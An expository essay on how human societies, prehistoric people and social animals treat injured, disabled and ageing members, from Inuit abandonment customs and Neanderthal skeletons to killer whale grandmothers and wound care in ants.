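The Ingalik, an Athabaskan people of western Alaska, also faced northern winters and occasional starvation. They told the anthropologist Cornelius Osgood in 1937 that they never abandoned a living person on a journey, for any reason. Anyone who did would be laughed at and accused of killing the person he left. Healthy people who moved to their summer camp without their helpless relatives would get a very bad reputation.

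Osgood recorded two exceptions to the Ingalik rule against abandonment. The Ingalik abandoned people during severe starvation, when they felt they had no choice, and they occasionally left old people behind in the winter village if they had nobody to care for them. He was reporting what people said about themselves, which may be kinder than what they did, and European influence may have changed their attitudes by then. Still, they had the rule and a way to enforce it, since anyone who left a relative behind had to face the neighbours afterwards.

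The Iglulik thought abandonment shameful too, but Samik told Rasmussen that his people saw "no wickedness" in how Arfeq treated Kigtaq. The difference may be partly practical. The Ingalik moved between winter villages and summer camps, but a Netsilik family might have to move many times in a bad winter, and each move made it harder to bring a slow walker along.

### What predicted abandonment or killing?

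The cases differ in whether the group was travelling, whether food was short, whether the person had close relatives nearby, and whether he or she could still manage without help.

| Case | Group moving | Food short | Close kin nearby | Needed help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kigtaq (Netsilik) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on journeys | Often left behind, but still alive |
| Seorapik (Baffin Island) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, on journeys | Died at her own request |
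| Nandla (Baffin Island) | No | Recently | Yes | Yes | Killed by deception |
| Father on the Diomede Islands | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | Failing | Killed at his own request |
| Landowner in Tamil Nadu | No | Not reported | Yes | Apparently not | Escaped |
| Women accused of witchcraft (Sukuma) | No | Sometimes | Usually | Not recorded | Killed |
| Old people without carers (Ingalik) | Yes | Not reported | No | Yes | Occasionally left behind |

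Moving camp made it much harder to keep a frail person. Someone who walks slowly is little burden to a settled village, but a hunter who has to go back for her may lose his morning's hunt. The difficulty of moving can explain why people left others behind, but it cannot explain killings in settled villages in India and Tanzania. Nor does it explain why Arfeq left Kigtaq out on the ice when most Netsilik families waited in camp for their old people.

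Hunger does not fully explain these cases either. Arfeq was poor even by the standards of his camp, and Miguel's results suggest that a sudden loss of income can make killing more likely. But Seorapik's village had food to leave for her. The Sukuma regions have about 12 per cent of Tanzania's population and two-thirds of its reported witch killings, although many other parts of the country are also poor and often suffer from drought or floods. Within Meatu, extreme rainfall increased killings mainly in villages where more people followed traditional religions. Local beliefs about witches therefore seem to matter as well as hardship.

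Hastening the deaths of old people does not require a harsh climate either. Miguel lists the Hopi, Fijians, the San of southern Africa and the Tiwi of Australia among the peoples thought to have done so, and none of them faced anything like an Arctic winter.

People without close relatives were in danger among the Ingalik, and the Iglulik made the village responsible for such people, presumably because nobody else would look after them. But in most of these cases the person's relatives were present and made the decision themselves. Rasmussen wrote that sons and sons-in-law decided what happened to old people. Relatives were the most likely to provide care, but an old person whose relatives turned against her might have nobody else to protect her.

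Losing the ability to look after oneself fits the Arctic cases best. It explains why a blind man in early middle age was at risk, and why respected old hunters were safe as long as they could hunt. It does not explain the plan to kill the landowner in Tamil Nadu, and may not explain most of the killings in Tanzania.

Visitors tended to record deaths more often than ordinary care, which weakens these comparisons too. Suppose a group left ten people behind, nine of whom could not keep up on journeys. If the group had waited for a hundred others who could not keep up, being unable to keep up would still rarely have led to abandonment. To find out what predicts abandonment, a researcher would also need to know about the frail people who survived, and Rasmussen's remarks about the old people who walked behind the sledges are among the few descriptions of them.

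### Did the victims agree?

Relatives could kill someone who had asked to die, but that person may have had few other choices. Seorapik chose between dying among her family and spending weeks almost alone in an empty village. She may have meant her request, but she probably would not have made it if somebody had been able to stay with her or carry her.

Old people could feel pressure to die even when nobody threatened them. Samik told Rasmussen that old people who could do no more usually helped death to take them, partly to spare their relatives trouble, and that it was remarkable that Kigtaq still hung on. She almost certainly knew of this opinion. Birket-Smith reports in *Caribou Eskimo* that among the Caribou Inuit, old or sick people had a moral right to end their lives, and pious children had a duty to help them. If everyone knows about such a right, an old woman may feel she has to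 explain why she is not using it.

This custom could also make a society look kinder than it was. If most helpless people asked to die before they became a burden on journeys, few would be left to abandon. Rasmussen might then have found only one case of heartlessness among the Netsilik even if old people were under strong pressure to die.

Men and women may also have faced different expectations. On St Lawrence most of those who asked to die were old men, and others admired their courage. A strong hunter who chose to die while he still had his reputation avoided losing standing as he weakened. The Iglulik left women behind more often than men, and the Ache reportedly killed women in particular. Perhaps men could more easily make their deaths honourable, while others decided for the women. The evidence is thin, however, and the main informants on St Lawrence were all men, who may have known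 more about men's deaths.

A request to die is more convincing when the person could safely have stayed alive. On St Lawrence Island, relatives argued against the first request, so if an old man kept asking, his family had at least told him they wanted him to live. Kigtaq's family did not kill her when she refused to die, but she had to sleep on the ice without a warm coat.

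## Did prehistoric people keep disabled members alive?

At least some prehistoric people kept disabled members alive. The clearest case is a man who lived in northern Vietnam nearly 4,000 years ago and survived for about ten years after he became paralysed. Many older and more famous finds, including several Neanderthals, are weaker evidence because the person might have survived without help.

A broken bone begins to heal within weeks if the injured person survives. After a tooth falls out, new bone slowly fills the socket. Unused limbs become thin, and a child's paralysed legs may never grow to full size. Researchers use such changes to estimate how long a person lived with an injury or disease, and then ask what help that person would have needed to live that long.

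Most of the uncertainty lies in that last step. Suppose 60 per cent of people with some injury survive for a year with care, and 40 per cent survive without it. A skeleton showing a year of healing is then only 1.5 times as likely with care as without it, which is weak evidence. If only one in a thousand would survive without care, the same skeleton is 600 times as likely with it. The evidence for care is therefore convincing only if the person almost certainly could not have survived without it.

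### The paralysed man of Man Bac

Archaeologists found the man in a cemetery at Man Bac. *Forager and farmer evolutionary adaptations to malaria* dates the site to about 3,900 to 3,500 years ago, when local foragers and migrant farmers lived there together. He died in his twenties or early thirties. In *Paralysis and severe disability requiring intensive care in Neolithic Asia* (2009), Oxenham, Tilley and colleagues diagnosed him with a severe form of Klippel–Feil syndrome, in which vertebrae fuse before birth, and concluded that he had been almost completely helpless for at least a decade.

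Tilley and Oxenham used his skeleton to develop a method called the bioarchaeology of care in *Survival against the odds* (2011). Tilley later set out the method in four stages, each building on the one before, in *Theory and Practice in the Bioarchaeology of Care*.

The researcher begins by describing the skeleton, diagnosing the disease and recording how the community lived. The skeleton at Man Bac had a fused spine and wasted limbs, and the villagers got much of their food by gathering, hunting and fishing.

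The second stage is to work out how the disease affected the person's daily life. This man could not walk, and he probably could not wash himself or fetch food. It is less certain how well he could use his arms. Archaeology's *Prehistoric People Cared for the Sick and Disabled* (2012) describes him as probably paralysed from the waist down, while Tilley and Oxenham call him quadriplegic (paralysed in all four limbs). If he had some use of his arms, he may have fed himself and done small jobs, but other people would still have had to bring him food and water.

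In the third stage, the researcher lists the help that the person needed. In *Tender hands*, Tilley separates direct support, such as feeding and nursing, from accommodation, such as giving someone lighter work or walking more slowly. The man at Man Bac needed a great deal of direct support. Somebody had to keep him clean and turn him regularly, because a person who lies still develops pressure sores, which can become fatally infected. If his carers turned him every four hours, they did so about 22,000 times in ten years.

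Finally, the researcher asks what this care implies about the community. Some people at Man Bac must have had food and time to spare, and they must have learned how to nurse him. Tilley and Oxenham also think his survival suggests something about his personality. This is much more speculative, since he would have needed carers to survive whatever his personality, and even a miserable man might have lived for years with their help.

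His care is hard to explain as an exchange of help. He was paralysed before he was an adult, so he had little chance to feed others first, and after a few years nobody can have expected him to recover. He may have been good company, or known things that other people found useful. His carers may have been his parents or siblings, but his bones cannot show who they were. If the village stayed in one place for most of the year, they at least did not have to carry him from camp to camp.

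### Toothless jaws

The oldest proposed case of care is an early human who died at Dmanisi, in Georgia, about 1.8 million years ago. This person had only one tooth and had lost most of the others long before death. David Lordkipanidze and colleagues, who described the skull in 2005, suggested that he or she ate soft plants and meat, got help from others, or both. *Comparative morphology and paleobiology of Middle Pleistocene human remains* (Lebel, Trinkaus and colleagues, 2001) made a firmer claim about a Neanderthal jaw from Bau de l'Aubesier, in France, which is between 169,000 and 191,000 years old. It argued that the jaw's owner had been unable to chew for at least six months and must have depended on companions for soft or prepared food.

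David DeGusta, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, replied that wild monkeys and apes also survive severe tooth loss, although nobody thinks their companions feed them. *Care-Worn Fossils*, a 2002 Science News report on the dispute, describes a spider monkey that lived for at least six months after losing many of its teeth. In 1956 the primatologist Adolph Schultz described chimpanzees that survived for months, and possibly years, without most of their teeth. If other primates can survive tooth loss without help, a toothless human jaw is not evidence of care.

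Lebel and Trinkaus answered that most of these animals had lost fewer than 60 per cent of their teeth. Those that had lost the most lived in the tropics and ate soft plants, while Neanderthals ate a lot of meat. Trinkaus added that baboons and ring-tailed lemurs that lose most of their teeth soon die or disappear from their groups.

Evidence from a bonobo called Sting has since weakened the first part of this answer. *A toothless bonobo skull challenges the notion of alternative subsistence strategies* (Surbeck 2020) reports that he lived in the Congolese forest for a long time without teeth. His group got about 60 per cent of its diet from fruit, and nobody saw its members raid crops. Sting was the lowest-ranking adult male and took no part in the 62 cases of food sharing that observers recorded. But he was present in only about 5 per cent of their hourly checks, so they could have missed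 some help.

Because their diets differed, a Neanderthal in a cold climate may still have found it harder to live without teeth than a bonobo surrounded by fruit. But a toothless Neanderthal could pound or cook meat without help, so the jaws are poor evidence of care, though they don't rule it out.

Surbeck argues that if the toothless fossils are excluded, the earliest candidates for such care are people with signs of mental or physical impairment who lived more than 500,000 years ago. He cites a child from Sima de los Huesos, in Spain, whose skull bones had fused too early, though more recent work dates the site to about 430,000 years ago. Nobody knows how badly the condition affected the child's brain, so it is unclear how much extra care the child needed.

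### Did the injured Neanderthals need help?

Shanidar 1, a Neanderthal man who lived in what is now Iraq about 50,000 years ago, had several disabilities. A blow had crushed the bone around his left eye and probably damaged his sight. He had lost his right forearm and hand, and he walked abnormally. Trinkaus and Villotte (2017), in *External auditory exostoses and hearing loss in the Shanidar 1 Neandertal*, found that bony growths had also blocked his right ear canal, leaving him hard of hearing on at least that side. They take his survival as further evidence that Neanderthals supported each other.

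The anthropologist Katherine Dettwyler had already questioned this kind of reasoning in *Can paleopathology provide evidence for “compassion”?* (1991), which discusses Shanidar 1 and two later finds. She argued that Shanidar 1 may have been a poor hunter but could still have gathered plants, cooked and done other daily work. In Mali, where she did fieldwork, people disabled by polio, leprosy or injury spun cotton, looked after relatives' children and worked as healers. Skeletal damage therefore does not show that a person was a burden.

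Dettwyler also objected to the word "compassion". She had seen people in Mali routinely beat and jeer at some disabled people, who survived anyway. Even if we know that a group fed someone, we do not know whether its members were kind, resentful or afraid of what others would think. This matters more to the question of why groups kept helpless people alive than to whether they did.

Dettwyler's objection changed the mind of at least one researcher, David Frayer. In 1987 he and colleagues described Romito 2, a youth of about 17 with a form of dwarfism who lived in Italy about 11,000 years ago, and concluded that others must have fed him and helped him across rough country. Dettwyler pointed out that in some African foraging groups, children of five walk with their mothers on long trips, so Romito 2 could have kept up or arrived later by himself. Frayer later told Science News that many researchers,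 including himself, had jumped to conclusions.

Dettwyler's objection applies less to Shanidar 1 than to Romito 2, but it still partly applies. A man with a crushed face or a newly lost forearm probably could not feed himself for some days or weeks, so somebody likely helped him. Such help is easy to explain, since he might recover and be useful to them again. Afterwards he may have needed little more than company, since a half-blind man who hears badly is safer from predators in a group. His companions could have provided that while giving up almost nothing.

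The old man of La Chapelle-aux-Saints, in France, is a weaker case. *The child who lived* (Conde-Valverde, Quirós-Sánchez et al., 2024) gives two dates for the layer where he was found, about 47,000 and 56,000 years ago, based on different methods. He had lost many of his teeth and had severe arthritis in his spine and hip. DeGusta's objection applies to the tooth loss and Dettwyler's to the arthritis, which must have hurt but may not have stopped him from walking or working.

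Many researchers nevertheless believe that Neanderthals looked after their sick. Spikins, Needham and colleagues, in *Living to fight another day*, describe the evidence for this as widely accepted. It appeals partly because many Neanderthals recovered from injuries, but apes recover from serious injuries too. When Bruce Latimer X-rayed ape skeletons in a Cleveland museum in 1993, he found that about 12 per cent of the injuries previously recorded as natural fractures were healed gunshot wounds. The number of healed Neanderthals would be good evidence of care only if injured Neanderthals survived more often than they would have without it, and we do not know how often they would have survived without it.

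### The child from Cova Negra

Conde-Valverde and colleagues studied a Neanderthal child who could not have repaid anyone for care. Their evidence is a skull fragment from Cova Negra, a cave in eastern Spain. A scan showed several malformations of the inner ear. One channel, the vestibular aqueduct, was 3.4 millimetres wide at its midpoint, compared with an average of 0.45 millimetres in six other Neanderthals. The child would have had severe hearing loss and attacks of vertigo.

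The researchers considered six syndromes that can cause such malformations and ruled out five, leaving Down syndrome. They estimated that the child had lived to at least age six, whereas none of five prehistoric infants whom other researchers had identified as having Down syndrome lived past 16 months. They argued that a Neanderthal mother on the move could hardly have given so much care by herself, so others in the group must have helped her.

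Several parts of this argument are uncertain. The fragment came from a disturbed, undated layer that contained tools from both Neanderthal times and later ones, and the researchers identified the species from the shape of the ear. Nothing else remains of the child to confirm the syndrome. Even if the child was a Neanderthal and had the syndrome, parents and other relatives feed every young child for years without repayment, and kin selection can explain why. The child is therefore better evidence of Neanderthals sharing childcare than of their willingness to support an adult who could never contribute.

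*Bony labyrinth morphology reveals deep population history and isolation among Homo sapiens* (Martin, Velemínský and colleagues, August 2026) weakens the argument a little further. The study compared inner ears from Africa and Eurasia and found 13 people with unusual inner ears, most of whom had lived in the Nile Valley within the past 10,000 years. The Cova Negra child was the only Neanderthal whose balance organs fell within this group's range. Twelve of the 13 people had at least one abnormality, such as an enlarged vestibular aqueduct, and 11 had lived to adulthood.

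Martin and colleagues could not assign the 13 to any particular syndrome, and they do not dispute the diagnosis of Down syndrome at Cova Negra. But their results suggest that people with somewhat similar ears often grew up, so the ear problems alone are not strong evidence of exceptional care. The match is imperfect because the child also had a malformed canal, which was nearly normal in the 13. The 13 also had ears more like a Neanderthal's than other modern humans do, so identifying a species from a diseased ear is slightly riskier. Two measurements of the child's cochlea, the part of the ear used for hearing, still suggest that the child was a Neanderthal.

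### Stronger evidence of help

Surviving an amputation is harder to explain without a helper. The anthropologist John Hawks describes a young person from Liang Tebo, in Indonesia, who lost part of a leg more than 31,000 years ago and lived for years afterward. If this was surgery, as the discoverers believe, somebody else almost certainly did the cutting and looked after the wound. The case is good evidence of nursing, but it does not show that the patient remained helpless, since people can do a lot of work with one leg.

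The case of a boy buried at Windover, in Florida, about 7,500 years ago is closer to that of the man at Man Bac. The boy had spina bifida, a condition in which the spine does not close properly before birth, and died at about 15. His limbs had wasted, he had a long-standing infection in one leg, and he had probably been losing feeling and movement for years. His group moved with the seasons. Dettwyler was sceptical of this case too, and the boy may have been able to do some work while sitting. But it is hard to see how he could have lived so long without anyone bringing him food or helping him travel.

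Evidence of treatment could reduce the guesswork about survival. *Earliest evidence for invasive mitigation of dental caries by Neanderthals*, published in May 2026, argues that Neanderthals treated decayed teeth. According to its introduction, earlier studies of recovery cannot establish whether anyone intervened. A treated tooth would be more direct evidence of medical skill, but it would not show that anyone fed a person who could no longer work.

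### The people missing from the graves

By 2012, according to Archaeology, researchers knew of about 30 prehistoric people who had apparently survived because others cared for them. We cannot infer from this number how common such care was, because the remains of abandoned people were less likely to last. If the Netsilik woman Kigtaq had frozen to death on the sea ice, her body would probably have ended up in the water. Other abandoned people would have lain in the open, where animals and weather destroy bones. Groups that cared for someone until death were more likely to bury the body, which helped preserve the bones.

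Even when archaeologists find someone who was left to die, they may not recognise that the person was abandoned. A newly paralysed person who dies of thirst within a week has no wasted limbs, and a wound that kills quickly shows no healing. Pomeroy, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for funerary behaviour and lethal trauma in a new Neanderthal individual*, report another Neanderthal from Shanidar Cave with a fatal injury. Such an injury can look the same whether companions nursed the victim for a day or abandoned them.

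Suppose 100 people became paralysed in each of two regions, and their families cared for 80 of them in the first region and 20 in the second. If archaeologists found one in twenty of those who received care and none of the others, they would have four skeletons from the first region and one from the second. They could not tell from these skeletons whether people in the first region cared for the paralysed more often, whether more people lived there, or whether its soil preserved bones better.

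Burial customs can also make disability look more common than it was. Popular Archaeology's *Skeletal abnormalities in Pleistocene people* summarises a study by Trinkaus that found more developmental abnormalities among early human fossils than modern rates would predict. Many of the more recent examples survived because people had buried them. If groups took special care to bury people who looked unusual, disabled people would be overrepresented in graves.

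Bones are least informative about the frail old. Dementia, failing sight and weakness leave little or no trace on a skeleton, and arthritis does not prove that someone needed care, because many people with it still work. An old woman fed by her family for her last five years may leave the same skeleton as one who gathered her own food until she died. The convincing cases of long care are a man in his twenties or early thirties and a boy of about 15, both with conditions that began early enough to change how their bones grew.

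## How do other social animals treat injured and ageing members?

Researchers can watch how a group of living animals treats a member that gets hurt or grows old, which they can't observe from skeletons. With insects they can also run experiments, such as cutting off ants' legs, returning the ants to their nestmates and counting how often they survive with and without help.

An old or disabled animal may stay alive because others actively care for it by feeding it, carrying it or cleaning its wounds, which takes effort. Others may instead simply tolerate it, which takes very little effort, and let it remain in the group, where it is safer from predators and can eat whatever it finds. The animal may also still be useful, since even if it can no longer breed or run, it may know where to find food. Only active care for an animal with nothing left to offer would be hard to explain as an exchange,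 and such care seems to be rare among mammals.

### Whales that outlive their fertility

Female killer whales off Washington State and British Columbia stop breeding in their late thirties or early forties. About 64 per cent of those that reach ten live to at least 45, and those that do live almost 16 more years on average. Sons and daughters stay with their mother for life, so an old female lives among her descendants.

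Nattrass, Croft and colleagues (2019), in *Postreproductive killer whale grandmothers improve the survival of their grandoffspring*, tested whether these females help to keep their grandchildren alive. They used annual photographic censuses from the 1970s to 2016, in which observers recognised each whale by its fin and markings, and selected the 378 whales whose maternal grandmother they could identify. Their best-fitting model gives a whale's risk of death at age *t* as

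*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(4.3*G* + 0.4*P* − 2.8*SG* + 2.9*M*).

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the ordinary risk at that age. *G* is 1 if the whale's grandmother died within the past two years and 0 otherwise, and *P* is 1 if she was over 45 when she died. *S* measures Chinook salmon abundance that year, with 1 as the average for 1979 to 1982. *M* is 1 for a male whose mother died within the past two years, which separates the effect of losing a mother from that of losing a grandmother.

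When *S* is 1, losing a grandmother who was still of breeding age adds 1.5 to the exponent, which makes the risk of death about 4.5 times as high. Losing a grandmother who was past breeding makes the risk about 6.7 times as high, so a young whale with a 2 per cent chance of dying in a normal year would have a chance of about 13 per cent.

Old females often lead their group around the salmon grounds and may share fish, which would explain why grandmothers appear to matter more when salmon are scarce. When salmon are a fifth below the 1979–1982 average, the equation gives a risk nearly 12 times as high after the death of a grandmother past breeding. The effect disappears at a salmon index of about 1.7. But the range for the salmon coefficient is −6.5 to 1.5, so the true effect of salmon could be zero.

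The deaths may also have had a common cause. An infection that killed a grandmother one year and her grandchild the next would look the same in the data as the loss of her help. Ward, Parsons and colleagues (2009) had analysed the same populations in *The role of menopause and reproductive senescence in a long-lived social mammal* and found no strong support for the idea that menopause is adaptive. Nattrass and colleagues had seven more years of data and separated the first two years after a grandmother's death from later years. An effect that fades as the young whales adjust is easy to miss if all the years count equally.

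Even if the effect is real, it concerns the help old whales give, and these females were still giving a great deal. Records of births and deaths cannot show whether younger whales feed a grandmother who is too weak to hunt. The study does show that an animal's survival can benefit its relatives after it can no longer reproduce, as people have argued for human grandmothers.

Help for grandchildren explains why a long life after breeding could evolve, but not why females stop breeding. Nattrass and colleagues point to competition within the family as the reason they stop. When a mother and daughter breed at the same time, the older female's calves are more likely to die. *Lack of intergenerational reproductive conflict, rather than lack of inclusive fitness benefits* (2023) uses the absence of such conflict to explain why long-finned pilot whales, unlike their short-finned relatives, have no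 long life after breeding.

Elephant grandmothers also help their grandchildren, usually while they are still having calves themselves. One way old females help is through their knowledge. When researchers in Kenya played recorded roars to elephant families, those led by older matriarchs reacted more strongly to male lions, which are more dangerous to calves than lionesses are. A matriarch who leads her family away from lions is contributing to the group, so her high standing is not evidence that elephants would support her if she could not lead.

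### Disabled and ageing primates

Baboons, chimpanzees and other primates sometimes care for a relative that can offer nothing at the time, but the clearest cases are infants. *Baboon thanatology* describes a male born about ten days early in October 2006. He was too weak to hold on with his back legs, so his mother sometimes walked on three legs to support him with an arm. By mid-morning she had left him on the ground while she looked for food within a metre of him. His three-year-old sister picked him up twice, and his mother hurried back when he cried. Nobody saw him after that day.

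Chimpanzees at Mahale, in Tanzania, kept a disabled infant alive for nearly two years, an age at which chimpanzees still depend on milk. She could not sit up by herself. Her mother held her with one hand while moving about, and an older sister helped to carry her. Kin selection can explain this care, as it can for the Neanderthal child from Cova Negra. A mother usually gains by feeding an infant that will one day breed, and she may be unable to recognise one that never will. Chimpanzees might treat a paralysed adult quite differently.

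Many Japanese macaques on the island of Awaji are born with missing or malformed hands and feet. Some grow up and raise infants, finding their own ways of walking, climbing and holding a baby. The rest of the group tolerates them and mostly treats them like any other member, but does little to help them. Their survival with little help supports Dettwyler's warning that a damaged skeleton is poor evidence of care. The toothless bonobo Sting seems to have lived much as these macaques do.

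Female rhesus macaques have fewer companions as they grow older, but they spend about as much time in company as before and concentrate on relatives and long-standing companions. Other monkeys still approach them. The old females therefore seem to be partly choosing to have fewer companions, rather than only being abandoned for better partners. Being a grooming companion also demands much less of them than gathering food for others would.

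Disabled macaques still find their own food, and macaques do not feed other adults in their group. A disabled adult therefore takes little from the others beyond its share of a feeding place, which makes it easier to tolerate. The same animal would be a much greater burden in a species in which some members feed the rest.

### Short emergencies

Animals help each other more readily when the trouble will soon be over. *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives* (2009) reports that dolphins have held injured companions at the surface to let them breathe, but it describes rescue as extremely rare among vertebrates. Its example from capuchin monkeys, which are known for helping each other, is based on a single interaction.

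*Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants* (2026) defines rescue by four conditions: the victim faces immediate danger, the helper responds in a way that fits the danger, the helper takes a risk or loses something by helping, and the helper gains no direct benefit. Researchers have reported such behaviour in primates, humpback whales and 25 species of ants. This definition excludes most long-term care, because a frail old animal is seldom in immediate danger. A list of species that rescue others is therefore a poor guide to which animals would support a helpless companion.

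Vampire bats are the best-known example of mammals feeding hungry adults. A bat that fails to find blood for two or three nights can starve, and its roost-mates may keep it alive by regurgitating some of their own meal. They feed relatives and also unrelated bats, particularly those that have fed them before. The hungry bat has usually just had bad luck. It can hunt again the next night and return the favour within weeks, so its prospects are much closer to those of Tooby and Cosmides's drowning woman than to those of a patient who needs months of nursing. This food sharing therefore gives no reason to expect that bats would feed a roost-mate with a broken wing for years.

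### Which injured ants go home?

Matabele ants (*Megaponera analis*) of sub-Saharan Africa hunt only termites. Columns of several hundred ants march up to 50 metres to the termites' feeding sites, where termite soldiers bite off some of the ants' legs or clamp on and do not let go. After the fight, the survivors carry injured nestmates home.

In *Saving the injured*, Frank, Schmitt and colleagues (2017) measured how being carried home affects injured ants' survival. On a typical raid of about 400 ants, nestmates carried three injured ants home, which adds up to 9 to 15 a day. The researchers made 60 injured ants walk back alone, and 19 (32 per cent) died on the way, compared with two of 20 healthy ants. Spiders caused more than half of these deaths. Almost none of the injured ants died when nestmates carried them.

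Without this help, a colony might lose three to five more ants a day. It produces only about 13 new ones a day, so replacing those losses would take a fifth to a third of its births. Frank and colleagues estimated with a mathematical model that rescue lets a colony sustain 28.7 per cent more ants. Nobody has compared colonies that rescue their injured with colonies that do not.

The rescued ants soon go back to work. Of 40 that the researchers marked, 38 appeared in later raids, some within an hour of being hurt. Ants that lose two legs stumble at first, but within 24 hours they learn to walk on four and run about as fast as healthy ones. In the raiding columns, 21 per cent of the ants had lost a leg or an antenna in an earlier fight.

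Rescue also takes little extra effort, because the column is already going home. When the researchers put injured ants in front of a column on its way out to the termites, the other ants ignored them. Helping then would have meant walking back alone through dangerous ground or carrying the injured ant into the fight. The ants rescued only members of their own colony, and attacked injured ants from others.

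An injured ant that reaches the nest is still in danger, because dirt can infect the wound. In *Wound treatment and selective help in a termite-hunting ant* (2018), Frank, Wehrhahn and Linsenmair cut two legs off each of 20 ants and kept them alone on ordinary soil. Within a day, 80 per cent had died. Of the ants that first spent an hour in the nest, where nestmates held up the stump and licked the wound, sometimes for four minutes at a time, only 10 per cent died. On sterilised soil, 20 per cent of untreated ants died, so infection probably caused most of the deaths. *Targeted treatment of injured nestmates with antimicrobial compounds in an ant society* (2023) reports that the ants can tell when a wound is infected and treat it with antimicrobial substances from their glands, which cuts deaths among infected ants by 90 per cent.

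The ants leave some injured nestmates behind. Frank and colleagues placed injured ants in front of columns returning from a raid. Nestmates carried home nine of 20 ants that had lost two legs, but only one of 20 that had lost five. The figure for ants missing two legs came from the team's earlier study, so conditions may have differed, but the gap is large.

Which injured ants get rescued seems to depend mostly on how the injured ants behave, rather than on helpers judging their injuries. A lightly injured ant releases chemicals that attract help, and when a nestmate touches it, it tucks in its legs and lies still like a pupa, which makes it easy to carry. An ant with only one leg left thrashes about, spins and does not respond. Nestmates examine it for longer than they do a lightly injured ant, but then they usually move on.

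To test whether nestmates were responding to the number of missing legs, the researchers crushed five legs without removing them. These ants lay stiller, and nestmates picked them up more often but tended to drop them because the broken legs stuck out. Coating ants that had lost five legs with the chemicals that signal for help also led to more attempts to pick them up, but few succeeded. Frank and colleagues suggest that an injured ant first tries to stand up and calls for help only once it can, so no ant has to judge the injury.

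This cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers put ants with only one remaining leg at the nest entrance, nestmates carried some of them out within half an hour. None of the nine came back in, and all were dead within a day. Whatever the cause, the nestmates were actively removing injured ants as well as failing to help them. In six colonies with 7,240 ants altogether, the researchers found 292 that had lost one limb, 46 that had lost two, 17 that had lost three and none that had lost more.

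The abandoned ants may have been beyond saving. The experiments do not show whether an ant with one leg would live if others fed it and cleaned its wounds, so the colony may be leaving behind dying ants as much as useless ones. The distinction makes no difference to natural selection here, since neither will work again, but it matters when comparing these ants with a human family.

### Amputation

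Florida carpenter ants lack the gland that supplies many other ants with antimicrobial substances, and they treat some leg wounds by biting off the whole leg. In *Wound-dependent leg amputations to combat infections in an ant society*, Frank, Buffat and colleagues (2024) wounded ants on the femur, the upper part of the leg, infected the wounds with bacteria and returned the ants to their nestmates. The nestmates amputated the injured leg of 21 of the 24 ants. All 21 survived, and the other three died.

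Those three might already have been weaker, so the comparison does not prove that amputation saved the rest. But when the researchers isolated infected ants and cut off the leg themselves, survival improved just as much, so amputation works even without other care from nestmates.

Nestmates treated infected wounds lower down the leg, in the tibia, differently. They amputated none of 24 such legs and spent about twice as long licking the wounds, 36 minutes in the first six hours compared with 18 for wounds in the femur. The muscles that pump an ant's blood through the leg lie mostly in the femur, so an injury there damages them and slows the spread of infection. This leaves time for an amputation, which takes at least 40 minutes. Bacteria spread too quickly from a wound in the tibia, even though it is further from the body. When the researchers amputated legs with infected tibia wounds, it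 helped only if they did so immediately after the infection.

The ants amputated uninfected legs nearly as often as infected ones (76 per cent of the time, against 88 per cent). They seem to treat any wound in the femur as dangerous. Another carpenter ant, *Camponotus maculatus*, also amputates as a precaution, and according to the University of Würzburg (2026) this doubles the survival rate of injured workers.

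Among carpenter ants, proximity seems to decide who nurses the injured, whereas a human surgeon might treat a friend or repay a favour. AlphaGalileo's *Ants* (2026) reports on a study published that July in which the space and company that ants shared day to day determined which of them cared for wounds. An injured worker doesn't need to have helped its nurse before. But it also loses only one of its six legs and can soon be useful again, so a few minutes of biting and licking gives the colony a worker back.

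### Old and dying workers

In many insect colonies, the members with the least time left to live do the dangerous work. Young Matabele ants mostly stay in the nest, while older ones go on raids. Workers of another ant species, *Myrmica scabrinodis*, take more risks once they are injured or poisoned. A colony loses little when such an ant dies, because the ant would not have worked for much longer.

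As workers of the termite species *Neocapritermes taracua* age, their jaws wear down and they become worse at gathering food, while pouches on their backs fill with blue crystals. If an enemy seizes an old worker, its body bursts and the crystals mix with another secretion to form a toxic, sticky liquid. Ageing workers therefore become more useful for defending the colony as their ability to forage declines.

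Dying workers often leave the colony. Ants of several species walk out of the nest when they carry parasites or are close to death, and honeybee foragers in poor health leave the hive and do not return. Dying ants may also stop calling for help. Workers of *Formica cinerea* try to free nestmates caught by an antlion, an insect larva that traps ants in sand pits, and may be caught themselves. *Moribund Ants Do Not Call for Help* (2016) reports an experiment, described by Frank and colleagues, in which ants that researchers had brought close to death with carbon dioxide were less likely to receive this help.

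These departures may be sacrifices, since a sick ant that dies outside cannot infect its sisters, but they could also be symptoms of the infection. Infected workers of *Myrmica rubra* seem to lose the ability to recognise nestmates or respond to them, and an ant in that state might wander off whether or not this helped the colony. The two explanations are compatible, because natural selection can preserve a symptom that happens to protect relatives. But leaving the nest is not by itself evidence that the behaviour evolved to protect relatives.

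Colonies also help some sick members. Honeybees gather more resin when parasites infest the hive, and the resin lengthens the lives of adults carrying *Varroa* mites, according to *Animal medical systems from Apis to apes* (2025). The resin protects the whole hive, so the bees do not have to choose which members to treat.

### Pupae that ask to be destroyed

A pupa, the resting stage between larva and adult, cannot walk away when it falls ill. In the garden ant *Lasius neglectus*, workers pull fatally infected pupae out of their cocoons, bite them and disinfect them, which kills the pupae before a fungus can spread from them. *Destructive disinfection of infected brood prevents systemic disease spread in ant colonies* (2018) showed that workers identify these pupae by chemical changes on their surface. It remained unclear whether these changes were just a by-product of illness or a signal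 produced by the pupae.

In *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025) tested whether the smell of sick pupae is a signal or a by-product of illness. A by-product should appear whether or not workers are there to smell it. The researchers infected some pupae with a fungus, gave others a sham treatment, and kept each pupa either alone or with two workers. Because workers' own chemicals rub off on pupae, the researchers first fed the workers sugar containing a heavier form of carbon, so that they could identify and exclude those chemicals.

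Two waxy compounds increased only in infected pupae kept with workers. Infected pupae kept alone showed the same immune response, but their smell did not change. The pupae therefore seem to produce the signal only when workers are there to act on it. When the researchers coated healthy worker pupae with the chemicals, workers unpacked them more often than pupae coated with a control extract, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The result was clearer with healthy queen pupae.

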